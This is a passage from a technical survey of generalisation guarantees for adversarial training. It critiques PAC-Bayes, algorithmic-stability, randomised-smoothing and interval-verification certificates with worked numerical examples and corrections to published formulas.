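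On unchanged inputs with σ_p² = 1/d, the robust posterior is slightly worse on five datasets and slightly better on Auto MPG and Wine Quality. Sabanayagam and colleagues suggest that robustness in Bayesian models may not always severely reduce accuracy. The results at this small radius are consistent with that, although both improvements are well within the variation between seeds. With σ_p² = 1/100, the ordinary posterior is better on all seven datasets.

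The paper reports no training losses, so none of these figures is a generalisation gap. The gaps were probably very small. With Abalone's roughly 2,900 training examples and ten features, the large-sample formula for least squares gives a standard gap of about 0.002, well below the 0.013 spread between seeds. The experiments therefore show which posterior predicts better under attack, but give very little evidence about whether robust training widens the gap.

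The paper reports no certificates for these datasets. If the noise variance was 1, even the smallest training set, with 275 examples, is too large for the corrected certificates at every prior variance tried.

### The synthetic check and the case for the certificates

For the synthetic check, Sabanayagam and colleagues plotted the certificates against the number of training examples, from 10 to 10,000, and compared them with losses on 10,000 test examples. They say the experiments show "non-trivial guarantees" and that the bounds capture the empirical behaviour.

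The published bounds lie above the test losses, but this was almost guaranteed because their moment terms alone exceed the loss of predicting zero, and even modest training achieves a lower loss than that. Many incorrect formulas would therefore have passed the same check, including the one with 1 − c in place of 1 − nc. With σ_x² = 1, the corrected certificates exist for almost none of the sample sizes in the plot.

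The bounds fall as the training set grows, much as the test losses do. The entire decrease comes from the part of the bound that depends on the data. For the ordinary posterior's standard certificate, that part falls from about 1.7 with ten examples to 0.50 with 10,000.

The paper also reports that the earlier certificate by Germain and colleagues is lower than its own. It attributes the difference to Germain and colleagues approximating the expected training loss, whereas the new certificate uses the actual value. But Germain and colleagues give an exact formula for that loss, and the two certificates are algebraically the same except for the constant ½ ln(2πσ²), which the newer one omits. That constant is −0.18 here, so any larger difference between the plotted curves must come from how they were computed.

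The paper accepts that its bounds may look conservative and defends them on other grounds. It presents them as the first rigorous PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarial robustness. An analyst can compute them without test data, and they cover both kinds of posterior and both kinds of loss. The paper also notes that other researchers have used PAC-Bayes bounds to choose settings and to train models by minimising the bound directly.

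That last use is still partly valid after the corrections. For a fixed prior and test radius, the moment term is the same for every posterior, so it doesn't affect which posterior has the lowest bound. When the training and test radii match, the robust posterior minimises the rest of the bound, which is the average adversarial training loss plus KL/n. This is a reasonable argument for the robust posterior as a training method. The same argument can't be used to choose the prior variance, because the moment term depends on that variance.

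### Keeping the discarded factor

Shalaeva and colleagues observed that changing λ, the weight on the data, can't alone make the moment term negligible. As λ approaches zero, the term for the standard loss only falls to 2.98, the average loss under the prior. For Gaussian data, however, they kept the factor that the earlier proof discarded, which makes a large difference.

At λ = 10, just below the limit of 1/c = 11.1 for this Gaussian prior, the moment term without the factor is 25 for any number of examples. The factor reduces it to about 0.10 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for 10,000.

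The drawback is that the certificate divides the KL divergence by 10 instead of by n. The ordinary posterior for 10,000 examples has a KL divergence of about 39, which adds 3.9 to its certificate. The posterior that minimises the certificate multiplies the average training loss by 10 instead of by 10,000, as though there were only ten examples. Because it learns less from the data, its certificate falls to 2.15 at β = 0.05, which is lower than the 2.75 from predicting zero. But its expected loss is 1.24, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary posterior.

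*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* gives a sufficient condition for Shalaeva and colleagues' moment term to go to zero as n grows. A Gaussian prior meets this condition only for small λ, but a prior with bounded support, which rules out weights beyond some size, meets it for every λ.

In the example, we can cut off the Gaussian prior at ‖θ‖ = 1, which removes weights that had a total prior probability below one in 10¹⁹. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, this reduces the moment term from infinity to 0.06, so the original difficulty came almost entirely from these very unlikely weights. The best posterior for this λ has an expected loss of 0.62 and a certificate of 1.12, compared with a certificate of 1.41 for the ordinary posterior.

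These calculations assume Gaussian inputs and noise, and they require knowing ‖θ*‖. The paper on linear autoencoders replaces the Gaussian assumption with bounded data because it studies recommender systems, whose inputs record only whether a user has interacted with an item. It evaluates the resulting bound on real datasets and describes it as tight. Shalaeva and colleagues extended their bound to dependent data such as time series, but in that setting the moment term may approach a positive limit instead of zero.

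For the adversarial loss, the same factor has no simple formula, but with Gaussian data it is a one-dimensional integral for each θ, because the loss distribution depends only on the residual variance and ε̂‖θ‖. An analyst could compute this integral numerically without the inequality that doubled the published term.

### Choosing λ after seeing the data, and using finite moments

The certificates above fix λ in advance, but the best value depends on a KL divergence that is unknown before training. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* avoids this by dividing the possible values of the KL divergence into ranges and covering all of them at once. This loosens the certificate slightly, by multiplying the KL divergence by 1.1 and adding about 5.6 to ln(1/β). The method needs one limit on the CGF that holds for every predictor, which the cut-off prior provides.

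That limit has to cover the worst predictor the prior allows, whose expected loss is 13.6, whereas the earlier calculation averaged over the prior. The certificate for the ordinary posterior with 10,000 examples is therefore 2.46, which is higher than the 1.41 obtained with λ = 50 but still below 2.75.

A further option is to drop the CGF and assume only that some moment of the loss is finite. This is a weaker assumption. A log-normal loss, for example, has finite moments of every order but an infinite exponential moment. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, build on a method from Pierre Alquier's doctoral thesis. They split the loss at a threshold n/λ. A standard PAC-Bayes bound for bounded losses covers the part below the threshold. If the expected p-th power of the loss is at most m_p for every predictor,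 the part above it contributes at most

( m_p/(p − 1) ) · (λ/n)^(p−1)

A high threshold makes this contribution small but weakens the bound on the part below. Balancing the two gives an error term that shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/p). With only a second moment (p = 2), the rate is 1/√n, and it approaches 1/n as p grows. Another version of the bound also holds when the analyst chooses λ after seeing the data. An earlier bound by Alquier and Guedj used moments of the loss around its mean, which can be much smaller, but its penalty grows in proportion to 1/β instead of ln(1/β).

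Squared loss with unrestricted weights fails this condition too, because m_p has to cover every predictor. With the prior cut off at ‖θ‖ = 1, every moment is finite, and the certificates for the standard loss with 10,000 examples and β = 0.05 compare as follows:

| Certificate | Posterior | Bound | Actual expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula, unproved at this sample size | Ordinary | 3.72 | 0.50 |
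| Predicting zero | None | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Discarded factor kept, λ = 10 | Best for λ = 10 | 2.15 | 1.24 |
| Factor kept, prior cut off, λ = 50 | Best for λ = 50 | 1.12 | 0.62 |
| Factor kept, prior cut off, λ = 50 | Ordinary | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Limit on the CGF, prior cut off | Ordinary | 2.46 | 0.50 |
| Second moment, prior cut off | Ordinary | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Fourth moment, prior cut off | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.50 |

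The fourth moment gives about the same result as the CGF, while the second moment alone is not enough at this sample size.

Moment bounds also extend easily to attacks. The attacker adds at most ε̂‖θ‖ to the size of the residual, so by Minkowski's inequality the eighth root of the residual's expected eighth power rises by at most ε̂‖θ‖. At ε̂ = 0.1, this raises the fourth root of the limit on the loss's fourth moment by less than 7%. With 10,000 examples, the ordinary posterior's certificate under attack is then about 2.9, compared with 7.6 for a published moment term alone. The certified value is still slightly worse than predicting zero, but it falls as the sample grows.

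## Training step by step: certificates from algorithmic stability

The certificates for bounded weights and for Bayesian regression depend only on the result of training, whereas algorithmic stability analysis tracks the training steps. Robust overfitting develops during training, so this approach could in principle explain when the overfitting begins as well as how wide the gap becomes.

### One gradient step

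The stability argument compares two training runs that use the same starting weights and random choices, but whose training sets of n examples differ in one example. If the final weights are a distance D apart, and the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the weights, then no example's loss differs by more than LD between the runs. The expected generalisation gap is therefore at most L times the expected distance.

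At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one training example and subtracts α times the gradient of its loss from the weights, where α is the step size. Usually both runs pick the same example. Suppose the loss is convex in the weights and smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most M per unit change in the weights. If α is at most 1/M, a step on the same example can't move the runs further apart. For instance, with the loss ½(1 − θ)² and α = 0.1, runs at θ = 0.99 and θ = 1.01 move to 0.991 and 1.009.

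At each step, SGD picks the replaced example with probability 1/n. The two runs then follow different gradients, each no longer than L, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αL. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2αLT/n, and the generalisation gap is at most 2L²αT/n. Hardt and colleagues proved this bound for ordinary training.

### What the attacker adds

The loss ½(1 − θ)² comes from predicting θx for an example with x = 1 and label 1. An attacker can now move x by up to 0.5. If θ is slightly below 1, the prediction is too low, so the attacker lowers x to 0.5. If θ is slightly above 1, the attacker raises x to 1.5. The gradient of the adversarial loss therefore jumps from −0.25 to 0.75 at θ = 1. The same step now takes the run at 0.99 to 1.015 and the run at 1.01 to 0.933, which quadruples the distance between them even though both runs used the same example.

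The adversarial loss is still convex, because a maximum of convex functions is convex, but it has a kink where the best attack changes. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that the smoothness of the adversarial loss depends on the attacker's constraint, and that near some weights there is no finite smoothness constant M.

In their 2022 paper on stability, Xiao and colleagues bound the size of the jump. The attacker's two choices both lie within ε of the original input, so they are at most 2ε apart. If the gradient changes by at most P per unit change in the input, the jump is at most 2Pε. A step on a shared example can then increase the distance by up to 2Pεα, and this can happen at every step, not just at the one in n that uses the replaced example.

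### Two bounds that more data does not remove

The first bounds for adversarial training did not use this limit on the jump. In 2021, Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, argued that the kinks make adversarial training less stable than ordinary training. They used a result that Raef Bassily and colleagues had proved for any convex loss, smooth or not. Convexity prevents the two gradients from pushing the runs directly apart, but the runs can still overshoot each other, as in the example. Since the gradients differ by at most 2L, each step adds at most 4L²α² to the squared distance. The resulting limit on the gap is of order

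L²α√T + L²αT/n

The radius doesn't appear in it. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the bound is the same for a negligible attack as for a strong one. Their own bound for convex losses is

gap ≤ 2LPεαT + 2L²αT/n

At ε = 0 this is the ordinary bound. The first term grows with the radius, the step size and the number of steps, and more data does not reduce it. For non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, each step can also multiply the existing distance by up to 1 + αM.

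For convex losses, one can combine the two arguments. An inequality in Xiao and colleagues' proof implies that a shared step adds at most 8P²ε²α² to the squared distance. This reduces the extra term from 2LPεαT to 2√2·LPεα√T. The new term grows with ε and T at the same rate as their lower bound on the distance, so their factor of T is unnecessary in the convex case.

With L = P = 1, α = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the terms are:

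| Steps T | Examples n | Term that shrinks with n | Extra term, Xing and colleagues | Extra term, Xiao and colleagues | Extra term, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 2 | 200 | 0.28 |

The second and third rows differ only in the amount of data, and their extra terms are identical. In the second and fourth rows, SGD makes one pass through the data, and the extra terms are larger for the larger dataset because a pass over it takes more steps.

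The gap itself goes to zero as n grows with α and T fixed. After T steps, the weights lie within αLT of their starting point. For a model with p weights, a covering argument bounds the gap for all weights in that region by order L²αT√(p/n). The extra terms therefore come from using the distance between two runs to measure generalisation. The lower bounds in both papers also concern that distance, and two runs can end far apart and still generalise equally well.

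### A test with logistic regression

*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extended the bound to distributed training. Each of K agents holds N examples, takes a gradient step on its own data and then averages its weights with those of its neighbours. The resulting bound has the same form as Xiao and colleagues', with KN in place of n.

They also combined it with a bound on how far training still is from its optimum. If every constant is 1, the part of the total that depends on training time is αT(ε + 1/n) + 1/(αT), which is lowest at αT = 1/√(ε + 1/n). With 100 examples, minimising the total means stopping at αT = 10 without an attacker and at 3.0 when ε = 0.1. With unlimited data and ε = 0.1, it still means stopping at 3.2, even though there is no longer any overfitting to avoid.

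The experiment used ten agents with ten examples each, 200 features and a 10% chance of a flipped label. The robust gap of logistic regression grew with both ε and T, as the bound suggests, but this does not support the mechanism behind the bound. With a Euclidean attacker, the adversarial logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖)), whose only kink is at w = 0. Once the weights have left zero, there are no more jumps in the gradient, so the widening gap probably has another cause, such as the attack pushing examples onto a steeper part of the loss curve. The step size of 0.03 was also about three times what the theorem allows for data of this size.

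The gap was smaller when all the agents communicated with one another than when they worked alone. The bound is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

### How fast the attack changes with the weights

Xiao and colleagues' argument uses only the fact that the perturbation stays within ε. If training adds the same fixed pattern to every image, the perturbation doesn't change with the weights, so there is no jump, but the argument still gives an extra term of 2LPεαT. Tian and Mao (2025) make this criticism in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*. They note that the bounds in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024), which build on the same idea, don't vanish as n grows either.

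Their alternative is to measure how fast the perturbed input moves when the weights change, which they call expansiveness. It is the largest value of

(distance between the two perturbed inputs) / (distance between the two sets of weights)

over all pairs of weights more than some distance c apart. Ignoring pairs closer than c keeps the ratio finite even when the attack jumps.

Write q for the expansiveness of the attack used to measure the loss, q′ for that of the attack used in training, and L_x for the most that the loss changes per unit change in the input. If q stays bounded however small c is, then

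gap ≤ (L + L_x·q) · (2L/(nM)) · Σ (2 + q′P/M)^t, summed over t from 0 to T

This falls as 1/n, but the sum at least doubles with every step. Even without an attack, it exceeds 10³⁰ after 100 steps, so the bound is vacuous for any real training run. For convex losses, the 2 becomes a 1, and without an attack the sum is T + 1. For strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below a positive minimum, a small enough q′ gives a bound that doesn't grow with T.

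The standard attack, projected gradient descent, doesn't have bounded expansiveness. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, so when a gradient entry is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can flip its sign and move that pixel the other way. For this attack, the bound approaches a constant of up to 2L_x·ε√d as n grows.

That constant is not very informative. No perturbation within the radius can change a loss by more than L_x·ε√d, so the robust gap cannot exceed the standard gap by more than 2L_x·ε√d, whatever the attack or training method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this limit is 3.5L_x. Tian and Mao acknowledge that the constant doesn't prove the gap persists, and that upper bounds may be inadequate to explain poor generalisation.

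Their experiments are more informative. They replaced the sign function in the attack with tanh(γz), which is smooth for small γ and close to the sign function for large γ. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a smaller γ had smaller generalisation gaps, both on unchanged images and under attack. Robust overfitting appeared at γ = 100,000 but not at γ = 10. However, the networks trained with small γ were vulnerable to the usual attack even on their training images.

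This suggests a simpler explanation, that the smoother attack is weaker. If a gradient entry is 0.001 and γ = 10, ten steps of size 2/255 move the pixel by only 0.2/255, out of an allowed 8/255. Training against such small changes is close to ordinary training, where the gap is narrow anyway. A second set of experiments varied the geometry of the attack step, and nearly all the variants had gaps above 30 points. The clearest exception changes one colour value per step, so ten steps alter at most ten of an image's 3,072 values. In both sets of experiments, low expansiveness comes with a weak attack, so the results can't show which of the two narrows the gap.

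### The timing of robust overfitting

We can test the stability bounds against Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch schedule, which cuts the step size tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. When the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces αT in Xiao and colleagues' bound. The three stages contribute to this sum in the ratio 10 to 0.5 to 0.05, so the bound reaches 95% of its final value by epoch 100. In Xing and colleagues' bound, the square root of the sum of the squared step sizes replaces α√T, and that term reaches more than 99% of its final value by then.

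Robust overfitting happens almost entirely after epoch 100. The bounds rise fastest while robust test error is still falling and are nearly flat while that error rises. Tian and Mao's bound at least doubles at every training step, so it doesn't indicate when overfitting begins either.

L, P and M may plausibly not be constant, and the loss may become steeper late in training. The explanation would then be whatever makes the loss steeper, which these bounds don't cover. The limit they give does loosen with longer training and larger radii. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why early stopping and averaging the weights over many steps both help. In the convex bound, the distance between the runs grows linearly when the step size is constant, so averaging over the whole run halves the limit.

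### Fresh networks trained on attacked images

Another way to study the timing is to look at the images the attack produces. At each step, adversarial training fits altered images, and the alterations change as the network changes. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, asked whether these images become harder to generalise from.

They saved the network at checkpoints during adversarial training. At each checkpoint, they used the saved network to attack all the training and test images. They then trained a new network from random weights on the altered training images, without further attacks, and tested it on the altered test images.

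On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error rose from 3.6% at checkpoint 80 to 23.89% at checkpoint 120, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 19% to 48.99%. Robust overfitting began over the same period. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where robust overfitting starts earlier, the error rose from 21.65% at checkpoint 20 to 38.52% at checkpoint 60. On MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting, the error stayed low. Stronger weight decay on CIFAR-10 narrowed the robust gap and also lowered the new networks' error.

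The new networks were never adversarially trained, so their errors must come from the altered images. If they fit their training images, as ordinary networks usually do, their gap on CIFAR-10 was about 24 points late in training, compared with about 4 for ordinary training on unaltered images. This is good evidence that part of the robust gap comes from the data the attack creates, and not only from the weights adversarial training produces.

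The early figures may make the network look more robust than it is, though. The attack uses the correct label to alter a test image, so the alteration can contain clues to that label. Early in training, the network could learn to use these clues while the attacks are still simple and regular, and some of the later rise could come from losing them.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. A network that memorises its training set probably develops a more irregular boundary between classes, which would make attacks on it more irregular and the altered images harder to learn from. The harder data would then be partly a result of overfitting.

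Tian and Mao measured this irregularity directly. They randomly shifted two copies of an image, attacked both and recorded the squared distance between the results. The average, which they call local dispersion, rose during training. The attacks pointed in more varied directions, even though they moved the images less far from the originals.

They also bound the gap by a quantity that increases with local dispersion, but this doesn't add much to the measurements. The bound applies to a function fixed before sampling, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter bound with no dispersion term. It doesn't cover a trained network, because the network depends on the sample.

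### Curvature and the learning rate

Xu and Zhang, in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, look for the cause in the shape of the training loss. They model SGD as a noisy process near a point where the loss is roughly quadratic. In each direction, the loss has a curvature λ, and the randomness of SGD scatters the weights with some variance. Their SGD uses momentum, which carries over 90% of the previous step, and it is stable only if λ stays below 3.8 divided by the learning rate.

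This limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A high learning rate therefore keeps the network out of sharply curved regions, and each cut in the rate allows it to enter regions of higher curvature. In a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, the largest curvatures stayed small until epoch 100 and then rose about fourfold by epoch 150. In a network trained normally, they also rose after the first cut but fell almost to zero after the second.

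Xu and Zhang connect curvature with generalisation by putting the distribution of the scattered weights into a PAC-Bayes bound. One term of the bound is half the sum, over all directions, of the curvature times the variance of the weights. This term drops when the learning rate falls, because the weights scatter less, and then grows as the curvature and the gradient noise increase. Robust test error also drops and then rises after the first learning-rate cut, so this account matches the onset of robust overfitting much better than the stability bounds do.

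The term matches the rest of training less well. It drops sharply again at the second cut, after epoch 150, but robust test accuracy keeps falling. The term is also part of the average training loss of the scattered weights, so an increase in it raises the bound's limit on the test loss but not its limit on the gap, and in robust overfitting the training loss is falling. The limit on the gap includes the KL divergence, whose main varying component stayed roughly constant within each stage.

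The best evidence that curvature matters comes from adversarial weight perturbation, which discourages sharp curvature by training the network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as its inputs. In Xu and Zhang's experiments, it kept curvature down late in training and improved robust generalisation. It also left the training loss higher, so the generalisation gap may have narrowed partly because the network fitted the training data less well.

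### What theory guarantees for early stopping

Some guarantees for two-layer networks don't assume convexity. Zhang, Wang and Arora proved in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) that a wide enough network with smooth activations behaves almost as though its loss were convex, if training isn't too long. The distance between the two runs is then of order α√T + αT/n, as in the bound of Xing and colleagues, plus a term for attacks weaker than the worst case.

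The required width grows with the square of αT, so the requirement also limits training time for a given width. With the other constants equal to 1, the first 100 epochs of Rice and colleagues' schedule would need about 15 million hidden units, assuming 128 images per step.

The extra term matters less here because Zhang and colleagues multiply the distance by the lowest robust training loss near the starting weights, plus small corrections for the step size and the attack's precision. If a network near those weights has almost no robust training loss, the limit on the gap is also small. In that case, with about n² steps, a width of at least order n² and a precise enough attack, the best robust test loss during training is of order 1/n. A good pre-trained network might provide such starting weights.

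They also show that the α√T term can be removed by taking steps on a smoothed version of the robust training loss, the Moreau envelope. Its value at weights W is the minimum, over all weights U, of the robust loss at U plus a penalty proportional to ‖U − W‖². The envelope has no kinks, and if one could find the best U exactly, the distance between runs would be of order αT/n, as in ordinary training. However, each step requires solving an extra optimisation problem. Even within stability theory, then, robust training can avoid the term that doesn't vanish.

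Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, use early stopping but not algorithmic stability. They train a two-layer ReLU network against a perfect attacker and stop once the weights have moved a set distance from their random starting values. They keep the weights from whichever step up to then had the lowest robust training loss. Close to the starting values, the network is nearly linear in its weights, so its Rademacher complexity is small.

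For any data distribution with two classes and inputs of limited size, they prove that the robust test loss approaches the lowest value any predictor could achieve as n grows. This holds, for example, with a width of √n and n training steps. With a well-chosen classification threshold, the robust error rate also approaches its lowest achievable value. The robust gap therefore goes to zero at any radius under a form of adversarial training.

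The guarantee is very loose for realistic sample sizes. One of its error terms is at least n^(−1/6)·d/√n, ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of training inputs and d is the number of values in each. For 50,000 inputs with 3,072 values each, this is about 2.3, which is more than the logistic loss of a network that always outputs zero (0.69). Li and Telgarsky also say that their stopping point probably comes much earlier than the start of robust overfitting. Their theorem shows that stopping early can be enough, but it doesn't explain why robust test error rises when training continues.

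## Randomised and verified networks: certificates small enough to use

With ten equally common classes, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so a certificate for an image classifier is useful only if it is below 90%. The norm bounds for trained networks exceed 10⁹, and the moment certificate for regression is worse than the loss from always predicting zero. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, computed the first non-vacuous adversarial certificates for neural networks. They did this by changing the classifier to one that draws its weights at random and labels each image by a vote among noisy copies of the image.

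### A vote among noisy copies

In randomised smoothing, the network uses one draw of the weights to classify many copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and outputs the most common answer. This vote makes it possible to handle the worst case over inputs.

Suppose a share v of the copies votes for the right class. An attacker who moves the image by a Euclidean distance ε moves the whole cloud of copies by ε as well. However the network divides up the space of images, this can lower the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − ε/σ) at worst, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The right class keeps its majority while that share is above one half, so

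certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(v)

With σ = 0.5, the main setting in the experiments, a radius of 0.5 requires 84% of the votes, a radius of 1 requires 97.7%, and 1.5 requires 99.9%. The formula holds for any weights, so it contains no product of norms.

Mustafa and colleagues count an image as an error if the vote is wrong or if its certified radius is below ε. This count is an upper bound on the adversarial training error, and computing it requires no search for the best attack.

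A PAC-Bayes bound then covers new data. If q is the certified training error averaged over the posterior ρ, then with probability at least 1 − β the adversarial error on new data is at most the largest p for which

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/β) ) / n

For a given posterior, the radius affects only q. Mustafa and colleagues certify the noisy network itself, which avoids the product of norms that appears in the spectral-norm bounds.

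Random weights make robustness harder. An attack of size ε can lower a linear classifier's margin by ε‖w‖, and adding noise to the weights w usually increases ‖w‖. If w has 100 entries and a length of 5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per entry raises the typical length to 7.1, so the attack lowers the margin by 41% more. Mustafa and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers and argue that smoothing the inputs compensates for it. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed networks' certified training error was lower than the training error of unsmoothed, fixed-weight networks under attack. This is good evidence for smoothing because the error measured under attack is a lower bound on the true robust error, while the certified error is an upper bound.

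### Most of the learning happens in the prior

The prior and posterior are both Gaussian. Mustafa and colleagues train the centre of the prior on 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 50% for MNIST. They train the posterior and compute the certificate on the remaining images, which is valid because those images had no influence on the prior. On CIFAR-10, a posterior that started from an untrained prior did no better than guessing.

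The certificate requires the posterior to stay close to the prior. The CIFAR-10 network has about 41 million weights, and 15,000 images remain for the certificate. Keeping the right-hand side of the bound at 0.02 with β = 0.01 requires a KL divergence of at most about 290. If the prior and posterior both have variance 0.01, the posterior's centre can then move a total distance of only 2.4 from the prior's. This is about 0.0004 per weight, while the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1.

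Mustafa and colleagues expected adversarial training to widen the gap between the certified training error and the certificate, but it made the network more robust and hardly changed the gap. This is consistent with the wide gaps measured in ordinary networks, because the certificate's gap covers only what the posterior learned from the last 30% of the images. Any overfitting to the first 70% raises the error on that last 30%, which counts as training error in the certificate.

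This happened in early experiments. Without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the prior often reached nearly 0% error on its training images, while the posterior's training error stayed around 50%. Mustafa and colleagues suspected that the prior was overfitting, and a dropout rate of 20% gave much better certificates.

The same 15,000 images could serve as an ordinary held-out set. Hoeffding's inequality would then add only 1.2 percentage points to the measured error at 99% confidence. The PAC-Bayes certificate is lower only if the posterior's extra training reduces the error by more than the difference between the PAC-Bayes term and the Hoeffding term.

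### How the certificate rises with the radius

The paper presents its results as curves over the test radius. On both datasets, it describes the certificates as barely above the certified error on held-out images. Each curve belongs to a single posterior, so the KL divergence stays the same along it. If the right-hand side of the bound is 0.02, for example, the certificate depends on the certified training error as follows:

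| Certified training error | Certificate for new images | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.6% | 5.6 points |
| 30% | 39.6% | 9.6 points |
| 50% | 59.9% | 9.9 points |
| 70% | 78.6% | 8.6 points |
| 90% | 94.9% | 4.9 points |

As the radius grows, the certificate therefore rises slightly faster than the certified training error until that error reaches about one half, and more slowly after that. Nearly all of the certificate's rise comes from the training error.

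The certificate can still rise faster than the true adversarial error. The held-out error in the comparison is also a certified error, so it doesn't show how many predictions an attacker could actually change. The certified error must reach 100% at some radius, however robust the network is. Mustafa and colleagues estimate each vote from 10,000 noisy copies with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 10,000 agree, the guaranteed vote share is only 99.93%, which limits the certified radius to 1.60 at σ = 0.5 and 0.80 at σ = 0.25. That may be why their certificates at σ = 0.25 collapsed from a radius of about 0.7. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit at σ = 0.5 only to 1.9.

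Because of this limit, no certificate at σ = 0.5 with 10,000 copies covers the usual CIFAR-10 attacker, who can change every colour value by 8/255. Such a change has a Euclidean length of 1.74. A certified radius of 1 covers changes of up to 4.6/255 per value, or even less if the paper measures distance after standardising the images, which its description does not specify.

Networks trained against attacks of larger radius had lower certificates at large test radii but higher ones at test radii below about 0.2. Smoothing did not give useful certificates for networks trained ordinarily and without noise.

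Mustafa and colleagues can't average over all possible weights, so they draw 300 sets and correct for the sampling error. The theorem in the main text divides this correction by the number of images, but the version in the appendix divides it by the number of draws. The appendix is right, because all the images share the same 300 draws. For a certified training error of 30%, the correct version gives 39% before the PAC-Bayes term, and the main-text version gives 31%. If the plotted curves use the main-text formula, they are up to about eight points too low. Many of the certificates would still be informative, but they would no longer be barely above the held-out error.

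Training and certifying on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors. With 15,000 images, 300 draws and 10,000 copies, certification alone takes 45 billion runs of the network. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2023) list this amount of computation as a limitation in *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, an earlier version of the work. They also note that the method covers only random weights and Euclidean attacks, although they expect to be able to extend it to other norms.

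### Random perturbations instead of the worst one

An earlier paper, *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021), draws perturbations from a probability distribution instead of taking the worst one. According to Mustafa and colleagues, it bounds a quantity that is never greater than the adversarial loss.

As in linear regression, random changes have much less effect than the worst one. For a CIFAR-10 image, a random change typically moves a linear classifier's score only about 1/55 as far as the worst change does. A classifier could therefore have a low error under random changes and still fail against nearly every attack.

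Viallard and colleagues show that the adversarial error is at most the average error plus the total variation distance between the random perturbations and the attacker's. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the average error is 2% and the distance is 0.6, the adversarial error is at most 62%. Mustafa and colleagues object that the distance is very hard to estimate. Without an estimate, the guarantee covers only new images with the same kind of random perturbation. The smoothing certificate covers every change within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker who has seen the drawn weights.

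### Verifying the training run

Stability bounds for adversarial training depend on constants that are unknown for real networks, such as how sharply the loss can change. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) instead uses a computer to verify how stable a particular training run is. The experiments use ordinary training and the standard loss, so they test the method but not its use against attacks.

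The verifier keeps an interval for every weight at every training step. The interval contains every value the weight could take if someone replaced any k of the n training examples. For example, if a weight lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and its input is 3, their product lies between 5.7 and 6.3. The verifier applies the same kind of arithmetic to the whole network and its gradients to compute an interval for the loss on any test example. The width of this interval limits how much the replacements can change that loss.

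Stability on one dataset doesn't guarantee stability on another. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore consider every possible number of replacements. By default, they multiply the interval width for k + 1 replacements by e^(−k/√n), take the largest result over all k, and multiply it by

exp( √(½·ln(1/β)) + 1/8 )

For β = 0.05 this factor is 3.9. The result bounds the expected standard gap, but it has a small additional chance of failing if the widths come from a validation set.

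With 500 examples and losses between 0 and 1, the bound can fall below 0.1 only if the intervals stay narrow for up to about 80 replacements, which is a much stronger requirement than stability to a single replacement.

The method requires only that the loss have a finite range when all n examples can change, and the verifier checks this. The loss need not be convex or smooth. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient, helps keep the range finite. With a cap of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and 100 steps, no weight can move more than 0.5 from its starting value, whatever the data.

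The verified networks are small. Most have one hidden layer of 16 units and were trained on 500 examples. One network separates odd from even MNIST digits using 50 numbers computed from each image, so it has fewer than 1,000 weights. Others classify ImageNet photographs or hate speech, but they work on features from a larger, fixed model. For networks trained for 100 steps, checking 100 values of k took 2.0 to 3.5 seconds on two L40 processors.

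Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than those proved earlier. The bounds loosen as the network gets deeper or trains for longer, because the intervals accumulate error. They warn that a smaller bound may reflect a more accurate verifier rather than better generalisation.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker give a looser bound on the gap of the model actually trained. It multiplies the interval width for n replacements by about 56 when n = 500 and β = 0.05. With losses between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if replacing the whole training set changes the loss by less than 0.02, which would mean that the model had learned almost nothing from the data.

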